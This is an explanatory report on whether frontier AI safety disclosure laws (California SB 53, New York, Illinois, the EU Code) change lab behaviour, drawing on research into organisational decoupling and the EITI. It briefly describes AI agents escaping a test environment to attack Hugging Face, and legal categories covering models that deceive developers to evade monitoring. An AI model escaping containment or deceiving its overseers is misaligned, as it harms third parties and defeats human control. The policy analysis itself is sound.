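# Will required safety disclosures change what frontier AI labs do?

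## What the laws require frontier labs to disclose

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. Until recently they mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public about their models' dangers. That changed in California on 1 January 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force. The European Union has similar rules, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that start to apply in January 2027. The American laws let each lab judge how much safety is enough, but require it to write down how it makes that judgement, publish the result, and act on it.

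A lab's published safety framework might commit it to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model is too capable. The lab could define "too capable" loosely, run the tests it would have run anyway, publish every required document, and release the model exactly as planned. Another lab with a similarly worded framework might find that its new model is too capable and delay the release for two months while engineers build better safeguards.

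The lab that ships as planned is engaging in ceremonial compliance, which means meeting the form of a rule, such as by publishing a required document, without changing the conduct the rule targets. Scholars of organisations call the gap between what a company formally says and what it does decoupling. If the duty to disclose caused the other lab's delay, accounting researchers would call the delay a real effect. The two labs can be hard to tell apart from outside, and much depends on who gets to see which information.

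### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which dangers

The Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

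Nearly all of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere. It also does not cover a chatbot that gives a patient bad medical advice.

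### The duties, and who can check them

The main required disclosure is the frontier AI framework, a document stating how a lab assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the risks of using models inside the company.

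SB 53 requires a lab to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no threshold, test or safeguard of its own. A lab that does very little outside evaluation can therefore comply by saying so. Once the lab publishes its framework, however, failing to follow it is a violation. This gives labs an incentive to make vague promises, because the state can more easily show that a lab broke a precise one.

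Anyone can read a lab's framework and check whether it covers the ten topics, but the facts that would show whether the lab follows it are inside the company. The Act creates no inspectorate and requires no audit. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030 and a safety protocol written "in specific detail". Neither requirement was in the bill the governor signed in September 2025.

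A lab may rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but it must review the document at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the reasons, but outsiders can compare the old and new versions.

A lab must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A lab may include all this in a system card, the report it publishes with a model on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The public therefore gets the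 lab's own summary of its tests. A model that only the lab's staff use needs no public report, however capable it is, because the requirement applies only to models released to third parties.

Separately, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab specifies. The Act restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and exempts them from the state's public records law, so the public cannot read them. The Act does not require the agency to review the summaries or explicitly empower it to demand the tests behind them.

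Incident reports go to the same agency, which in this case does have a duty to review them. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
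- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four kinds of incident that labs must report require that harm has already occurred. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the lab would not have to report it until someone was hurt. Members of the public may also file reports, but they cannot read the ones that labs file. They will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027.

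The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, and by a large one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. "Misleading" may include selective framing, where a lab chooses or orders true facts so as to hide the unfavourable ones, but someone would have to know about the hidden facts to detect this. Labs may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years.

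Employees are best placed to notice when a lab's conduct differs from its documents. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who raised the concern every month, and pass the disclosures to officers and directors each quarter. An earlier draft protected employees in general, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed the group. But California's general whistleblower statute still protects any employee in the state who reports a breach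 of SB 53, according to a guide to these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the disclosure duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

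The people who worked on the law's design call this arrangement "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Three of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. The report supports this approach but concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The Act's provisions for company disclosure are much more developed than its provisions for checking what companies disclose.

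### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a broader bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large parts of the two texts now match word for word, but New York's is generally stricter where they differ. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a lab must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework. It needs approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. The office can also write rules,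 and the labs pay its running costs. Labs will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the office, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers whether the lab followed the required procedures, and METR notes that the statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

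The EU's AI Act binds every company whose model crosses its threshold, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it meets the Act. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to a regulator, the European AI Office, and publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. The public therefore sees less than in California, but the regulator should see much more, including a justification for accepting the remaining risk. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

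| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; for most duties, revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions |
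| Framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Report on a new model | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office before the model enters the EU market |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
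| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of procedures | Independent evaluators for most new models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The position in December 2026

SB 53 had its first public test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the attack below the Act's reporting threshold. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes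 OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes.

The request came ten days before the legislative session closed, and there is no sign that legislators acted on it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two other new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI. In November, the Carnegie report still listed better reporting of serious incidents as future work. This evidence is indirect, and a minor technical amendment could have passed without much notice, but an extension to unreleased models would have made the news.

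In mid-November, the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public of strict control over its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint's cover lists the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim in California can rest on breaches of other laws.

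Congress could still pre-empt the state laws, meaning override them with federal law, and SB 53 expressly gives way if that happens. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state laws for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Later that month, according to WilmerHale, executives of the top AI companies met President Trump to endorse a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Neither draft had become law by early December.

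The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It is still unclear whether or how it has used that power.

### Documents that came before the laws

The main labs were publishing frameworks before any law required them to. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had made this an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding.

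The effect of these laws is hard to measure. Counting safety frameworks before and after January 2026 would not help much, since many already existed. There is also no good comparison group, because SB 53 took effect for every large developer on the same day. Several of them had been under the EU's rules for five months by then, so a change in a lab's behaviour in early 2026 could have come from either law, from competition, or from the models becoming more dangerous. Older disclosure rules often applied to some companies and not to others, or to the same companies at different times, which gave researchers a much better chance of isolating the effect of required disclosure.

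## Why organisations comply on paper: research on decoupling

Decades before the first AI safety framework, sociologists were studying organisations that adopt policies and then ignore them. Their work explains why ceremonial compliance is so common and why it can happen without dishonest managers. Later researchers counted how often companies do what they announce, and looked for what distinguishes the companies that follow through.

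### How a policy comes apart from the work

In the 1970s most theorists assumed that organisations have departments, rules and plans because these coordinate the work. But researchers who observed organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules and many decisions had no effect. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why formal structures kept spreading if they did so little to coordinate work.

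Meyer and Rowan start with society's shared beliefs about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel office or a safety department. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion reinforce these beliefs. Meyer and Rowan call them "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. An organisation with the expected parts looks legitimate, which helps it raise money and survive, while one without them looks negligent. A company may, for example, hire economists whose forecasts nobody reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

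The parts an organisation is expected to have then interfere with its work. They cost money, and they follow general rules that may not fit particular cases. A curriculum that the government prescribes, for example, may not suit the children in a given classroom. The rules also often contradict one another, because regulators, professions and funders each have their own expectations.

Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation in this position can decouple, which means keeping its formal structure while letting staff do the work in their own way. This avoids the problems with its other options. Refusing to conform would lose it support, and following every rule rigidly would harm the work. Admitting that the rules don't fit the work, or promising to reform them later, would discredit the structure it has now. When an organisation decouples, managers delegate to professionals and supervise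 them lightly. They keep goals vague (in Meyer and Rowan's words, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients") and avoid collecting data on results.

Inspection threatens this arrangement because an inspector might find the gap between policy and practice, and even a clean inspection implies that somebody doubted the organisation's good faith. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect organisations to minimise inspection or make it ceremonial. They also expect accreditors, trustees and government agencies to help, often by taking credentials and vague goals at face value, because a relationship built on trust is more stable for them too.

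Meyer and Rowan write that the good faith in decoupled organisations is often real, and that committed staff work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. They accuse nobody of fraud and take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse. They expect decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught a graduate badly. A frontier AI model falls in between, since any user can judge whether it writes good code but few people outside the lab can judge whether it could help someone build a weapon.

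The 1977 paper illustrates its theory with examples but does not test how common decoupling is or why some organisations do carry out their policies.

### Policies that nobody follows and policies that do not work

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell reviewed the research that followed and argued that it had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. A factory might put up a no-smoking sign, for example, while its workers go on smoking. They distinguished this from means–ends decoupling, in which the organisation carries out the policy but the policy does not serve its goal. A company might require a yearly course on spotting scam emails and record that all its staff finished it, even though they still click the same links as before.

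Bromley and Powell see growing pressure on organisations to align their policies with their practices, partly because of demands for accountability and transparency. An organisation under that pressure hires compliance staff and follows its procedures, but the pressure may not make those procedures effective. SB 53 makes a lab's framework binding, so it directly addresses policy–practice decoupling. It does much less about a framework that a lab follows to the letter but that would not prevent a catastrophe. Illinois's yearly audit of procedures has the same limit.

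A gap between policy and practice need not be deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers meant to evade the demands on them, while in other companies the gap emerged because managers in different parts of the company responded separately, without coordination.

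### When companies carry out what they announce

The gap between policy and practice is usually hard to measure across hundreds of companies because outsiders cannot see the practice. Share buybacks are an exception. A company's board approves a plan to buy a stated number of the company's own shares. Investors tend to like these plans, partly because they give shareholders spare cash that executives might otherwise waste. But the plan sets no date, and the company does not have to buy any shares.

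Westphal and Zajac (2001, *Decoupling Policy from Practice*) followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 share buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a plan was open, the company bought an average of 9% of the shares it could still buy under the plan. On their earlier plans, the companies had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

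Westphal and Zajac then examined which companies followed through. They measured the chief executive's power over the board with an index of four facts: how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined since the executive took over, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms that had neglected their own buybacks, and this effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Companies that had earlier adopted executive incentive plans but granted few shares under them were also less likely to follow through. Westphal and Zajac conclude that leaders learn decoupling from their own past and from their peers, and use it when it serves their interests.

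These effects are consistent but small. By the paper's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power cut yearly purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9. A company may also have a good reason to drop a buyback, such as a new project that needs the cash. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance, and argue that surprises are unlikely to be correlated with the chief executive's power. That seems right, but the study is still better evidence about which companies decouple than about how much of the unbought 57% was ceremony.

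Companies carried out less of their plans where pension funds and other institutions, which were supposed to be applying the pressure, held more of the stock. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), an earlier study of over 400 corporations across ten years, found that share prices could rise when a company adopted an executive incentive plan, even if it never used the plan. Adopting a plan for show also made more substantive reforms less likely. An empty policy can therefore do harm, because it satisfies people who would otherwise have pushed for a real one.

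Regulators may check more carefully than shareholders. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether American industrial facilities kept such commitments under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with a poor compliance history, where the public most needed the commitments to be kept, were significantly less likely to keep them.

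Short and Toffel also found that facilities kept their promises more often if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is consistent with the finding about surveillance. Close surveillance makes a broken promise more likely to be noticed, while an explicit threat draws promises from facilities that only want the threat to go away and may weaken any sense of obligation among the rest. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on companies' willingness to do the right thing but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Regulators choose which facilities to watch, so some of the difference between closely and lightly watched facilities could have other causes.

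### Choosing what to report, and what counts as compliance

A company that has to disclose its conduct can make the conduct look better than it is, most simply through selective framing. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel measured this for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used estimates from Trucost, a research firm, of the pollutants each company produced and the cost of the damage each pollutant caused. For each company, they took the share of its pollutants that it reported and subtracted the share of its total damage that those pollutants caused.

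In the worked example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and reports figures for 22 of them, or 81%, which looks very open. But those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, so the company scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company has left out its worst pollutants, and a negative score means it has left out only minor ones.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. An increase of one standard deviation in damage went with a selective disclosure score 0.44 standard deviations lower. Marquis and Toffel suggest that heavy polluters attract scrutiny and have more to lose if caught misleading the public. Their other results support this. Civil liberties and the number of environmental groups per head in a company's home country made no difference on their own, but both strengthened the effect among heavy polluters. Companies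 with shares on a foreign stock exchange, which usually means stricter reporting rules, were also less selective. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* appeared in its final form in 2016, with Yanhua Zhou as third author and the same main result.

A company that reports nothing scores zero on this measure, the same as one that reports everything, but the results barely changed when the researchers excluded companies that reported nothing. A harder problem is that greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in some energy-intensive industries, so a steelmaker can earn an excellent score by publishing only its greenhouse gas figure. This may partly explain why heavy polluters appear candid, although the study controls for industry and for countries' climate commitments. The study also gives less support to the popular picture of corporate greenwashing than its subject suggests. The average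 score was below zero for companies with a foreign listing (−0.106) and without one (−0.051), which means that the typical company reported a larger share of its damage than of its pollutants.

Where a law is vague, companies can also shape what counts as obeying it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not spell out what they had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they responded. They created special offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules as visible signs of compliance. As these measures, largely designed by managers, spread, they became the accepted meaning of compliance. Such measures may require little change in practice. In a separate case study by Edelman and colleagues, summarised by Westphal and Zajac, an affirmative action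 officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over hiring and promotion.

Courts can then adopt the companies' version. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. An anti-harassment policy with a complaints procedure became the standard evidence of such care. SB 53 leaves similar room, and judges or regulators could easily come to use the first few years of frameworks as their standard for what is reasonable.

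### Paper policies that became real

Organisations sometimes begin to follow policies they first adopted only for show, which researchers call recoupling. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes this happening at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal budgeting procedure to satisfy outsiders, but its managers went on dividing up the money as they always had. To run the procedure, the agency hired staff who believed in it. As these staff grew in number and influence, the agency began to follow the procedure.

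Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) follows an American elementary school where teachers had long enjoyed considerable freedom in their classrooms, whatever the official accountability policy. A new principal enforced the policy, which brought practice into line with it but caused turmoil. Teachers lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work, and many turned against the principal. Meyer and Rowan had argued that decoupling protects organisations from this kind of conflict.

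Both are studies of single organisations, so they show that recoupling can happen but give little evidence of how often. They also contrast with Westphal and Zajac's finding that companies which have neglected one policy tend to neglect the next. The difference is likely due to staffing, because nobody's career depends on whether a company completes its buyback, whereas a budgeting system or an accountability policy comes with people whose job is to make it work, and some of them will be committed to it. A safety framework is more like the budgeting system, at least if the lab hires people to run it and does not just have its lawyers draft it.

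### The cost of changing and the cost of getting caught

Economists would start from the incentives. In the model of law-breaking that Gary Becker published in 1968, people weigh what they gain from an offence against the likely punishment. Applied to a company with a policy it is not following, this gives a simple rule. Changing its conduct pays when

*C* < *p* × (*F* + *R*)

where *C* is the cost of the change, *p* is the chance that someone catches the company if it does not change, *F* is the penalty and *R* is the loss of reputation that follows.

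Suppose a chemical company has promised to inspect its storage tanks every month, at a cost of $10 million a year. If someone discovers that it has skipped the inspections, it will pay a $1 million fine and lose $40 million in business. With a 10% chance of discovery each year, skipping them costs an average of 0.1 × $41 million = $4.1 million, so the company saves money by complying only on paper. Tripling the fine raises the expected loss only to $4.3 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 25% instead brings it to $10.25 million, which makes the inspections just worth doing. When fines are small relative to a company's revenue, as SB 53's are, the pressure to comply must come mostly from the risk of detection and damage to the company's reputation.

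The rule fits what Short and Toffel found about surveillance and what Marquis and Toffel found about heavy polluters, but it leaves out some ways to avoid the consequences of decoupling. The chemical company could rewrite its policy to promise "regular" inspections, which costs almost nothing and leaves little to catch. The executive who makes the decision may also not bear the consequences. A powerful chief executive who cancels a buyback keeps control of the cash, while shareholders bear most of any damage to the company's reputation. The rule also doesn't cover means–ends decoupling. If the company inspects its tanks every month with a method that cannot detect cracks, it has kept its promise, so there is no breach to punish.

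### Telling the two kinds apart

Outsiders can look for policy–practice decoupling by comparing the policy with records of what people did. A neglected policy often has no budget and nobody whose job is to carry it out. Staff may write the required assessment after the decision it was supposed to inform. The organisation's conduct may look the same in the year after it adopted the policy as in the year before. According to Meyer and Rowan, decoupling also shows up across a whole industry when companies have nearly identical formal structures but widely different practices. Share buybacks make the comparison easy, because anyone with the data can count the shares repurchased. For most policies, the records are inside the company, so outsiders depend on inspectors, whistleblowers or lawsuits to see them.

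Under means–ends decoupling, an organisation's records look excellent. The policy has a budget and a team that completes every step on time. But the organisation's reports count activities, such as courses completed, meetings held or tests run, and either nobody collects data on results or the results do not change. Organisations that follow the policy closely do no better than those that follow it loosely. Inspecting the organisation's files would not settle whether the policy works, because often nobody has gathered that evidence.

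Evidence of whether a policy works is especially scarce for policies against rare disasters, including the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks address. A chemical plant can go twenty years without an explosion whether its precautions are good or useless. Investigators learn more from near misses than from the clean record. They also learn more from deliberate trials, in which someone plants a fault and checks whether the inspectors find it.

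## The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) compares companies' records of what they paid governments for oil, gas and minerals with the governments' records of what they received, and publishes the result. Its founders hoped this would ease the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in these resources to suffer from corruption and slow growth. These payments are easier to trace than the effect of a safety policy, because both the company and the government should have a record of them.

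Companies seldom published their payments to governments voluntarily. *Voluntary Self Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* examined 461 pairings of an oil or gas company with a country where it operated, using data from 2006 and 2009. In 93% of them, the company disclosed nothing about what it paid the government. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, proposed the initiative in 2002. Countries, companies and civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, agreed its principles the next year, according to the EITI (2023) Standard, the initiative's current rulebook. By June 2024, 56 countries were taking part, according to UK EITI's *The new EITI Standard* (2024).

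### How the initiative works

Governments join the EITI voluntarily. Each one names a senior official to lead the work and sets up a multi-stakeholder group of officials, company representatives and members of civil society. Each year the oil, gas and mining companies in the country report what they paid in taxes, royalties, licence fees and bonuses, and government agencies report what they received. An independent administrator, usually a large accounting firm, reconciles the two sets of figures, and the group oversees the published report. The reconciliation covers all extractive companies active in the country, and the government must penalise those that refuse to provide data, as Rauter explains in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures* (2020).

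A separate process called validation checks whether the country follows the EITI's rules. Under the original system, a country began as a candidate and became "compliant" if it passed. *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2017) reports that an average of 2.8 years passed between a government's commitment and its candidacy, and another 4.3 before it reached compliance. In a clear case of policy–practice decoupling, Uganda announced in 2008 that it would join but was still not a candidate in early 2016.

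Since 2016, validation has graded countries in more detail and set deadlines, and a country that misses them can lose its membership. Under the EITI's validation guide, however, only "required" disclosures count towards the overall assessment, not those that are "expected" or "encouraged".

### What a reconciliation can reveal

Suppose that three companies pump oil in the same country, and that the administrator receives these figures for last year:

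| Company | Payment the company reports | Receipt the government reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $120 million | $120 million | $0 |
| Birch | $80 million | $68 million | $12 million |
| Cedar | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Total | $230 million | $218 million | $12 million |

The $12 million gap at Birch may have a harmless explanation. Birch might have paid in December and the tax office recorded the money in January, or the two might have used different exchange rates. The administrator asks both sides for bank records. If these show that the money went into an account the treasury does not control, the public learns the amount, the date and the payer.

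Cedar's figures match, but Cedar is the more corrupt company. Its contract should have set a royalty of 20%, which would have brought in $60 million. Its managers bribed a minister to set the rate at 10%, so it owed, paid and reported $30 million. The bribe went to a foreign bank account and appears in neither set of figures. Somebody would have to compare Cedar's contract with those of similar companies and ask why the rate was so low to find it.

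The table also doesn't show what happened to the $218 million that reached the treasury. The government could have spent it on clinics or on inflated contracts for the president's relatives. Kasekende, Abuka and Sarr (2016) stress this limit in *Extractive Industries and Corruption*, because patronage in resource-rich countries depends more on secrecy about spending than on secrecy about revenue. The EITI has since extended its requirements to licences, contracts, the real owners of companies and some information about how governments use the revenue. But for much of the period that researchers have studied, a country could follow the rules faithfully while its officials kept stealing by other routes, which would be means–ends decoupling.

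### Did member countries become less corrupt?

Nobody can count bribes across dozens of countries, so most evaluations rely on indices of perceived corruption, which combine surveys and expert assessments. The World Bank and the campaign group Transparency International each publish one.

Sovacool, Walter, Van de Graaf and Andrews (2016) studied the first 16 countries to reach compliance, using data from 1996 to 2014. On most measures these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and no better than other countries, as Hakner (2016) reports in *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds*. The comparison groups included poor countries and members of the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC. Members and non-members improved at similar rates on corruption, political stability and the rule of law, according to Cook (2016), in *How Effective Is the Extractive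 Industries Transparency Initiative?*

Kasekende and colleagues took 64 resource-rich countries, dropped Norway as an outlier, and compared the change in World Bank corruption scores between 2002 and 2010 for 33 members and 30 non-members. They found no significant difference in a simple regression. But the countries that joined were poorer, attracted less investment and started with worse corruption scores than the others, so the researchers estimated two equations together, one for which countries joined and one for how their scores changed. This method needs a factor that affects joining but has no direct effect on later changes in corruption. They chose investment in 2002, reasoning that countries short of investment join to reassure investors.

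With this correction, members' scores were 0.06 to 0.07 worse than they would otherwise have been, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about as large as the typical variation between countries in how much their scores changed. The result depends heavily on the questionable assumption about investment. For example, a country that attracted little investment in 2002 might have been recovering from a war, and the recovery could affect corruption too. The study is better evidence that membership brought no visible improvement by 2010 than that it did harm.

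In *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion when they tested whether membership limits the damage that mineral wealth does. They used yearly changes in Transparency International's index from 2002 to 2011. Countries that depended more on minerals tended to fall on the index. After controls for income and growth, a commitment to the EITI offset 76% of this tendency, and candidacy more than offset it. The gains continued in compliant countries but were slower and statistically weaker. In a separate comparison of 93 countries over the whole period, about four years of candidacy offset the effect of mineral wealth.

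### Why the studies disagree

Countries choose whether to join, which can bias a comparison in either direction. The EITI will look worse than it is if troubled governments join to repair their reputations, and better than it is if the governments that join were already reforming. Papyrakis and colleagues used a statistical method called random effects, which assumes that lasting differences between countries that the model leaves out are unrelated to the factors it includes. That is hard to believe when countries select themselves. They chose the method because mineral wealth and democracy barely change from year to year, so their effects are hard to study using only changes within each country.

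The studies also covered a short period. Kasekende and colleagues' data end in December 2010, when there were 28 candidates and only five compliant countries. Sovacool and his co-authors had four more years of data, but one of their comparisons counted any country that joined before 2014 as a member. If the EITI takes years to work, including recent joiners would hide its effect.

The World Bank warns against comparing its corruption scores from different years because the scale changes annually. *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* (Fenton Villar, 2022) instead used a newer index that draws on 17 surveys and is easier to compare over time. It gave more weight to the non-members that most resembled members at the outset, then compared how the two groups changed. Members' corruption scores improved significantly more than those of non-members, and the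 evidence was strongest for countries that had reached full compliance.

This is probably the best design of the four because it addresses both the index problem and the selection problem, though weighting can only balance differences that researchers have measured. Studies of single countries have had mixed results. Several compare a member with a weighted blend of non-members chosen to match its earlier record. Fenton Villar reports that perceived corruption fell in Zambia after it committed to the EITI and fell marginally in Trinidad and Tobago, but did not fall in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru.

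All of these studies have a weakness that better statistics cannot fix, because they rely on indices of how clean governments look, and governments join the EITI partly to look cleaner. An expert who knows that a country has just passed an international transparency review may give it a better rating, even if its officials take as many bribes as before. Members do seem to benefit in another way, as Rustad and colleagues cite research showing that countries receive more aid the longer they have been in the EITI. This gives a government a reason to stay whether or not it intends to reform.

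Rustad and colleagues reviewed 45 studies containing 140 verdicts on whether the EITI had met a particular goal. Verdicts were favourable 72% of the time for goals such as recruiting countries and spreading the norm of transparency, 44% for operational goals such as producing reports and involving civil society, and 23% for development goals, including less corruption and better living standards. Only two of 14 verdicts found that the EITI had succeeded in promoting public understanding and debate, and none of ten found success on governance, sustainable development or living standards. Counting verdicts gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, lists its confidence in the review as low in an evidence map. Even so, researchers less often found success on goals further from the EITI's own procedures, which is the pattern means–ends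 decoupling would produce.

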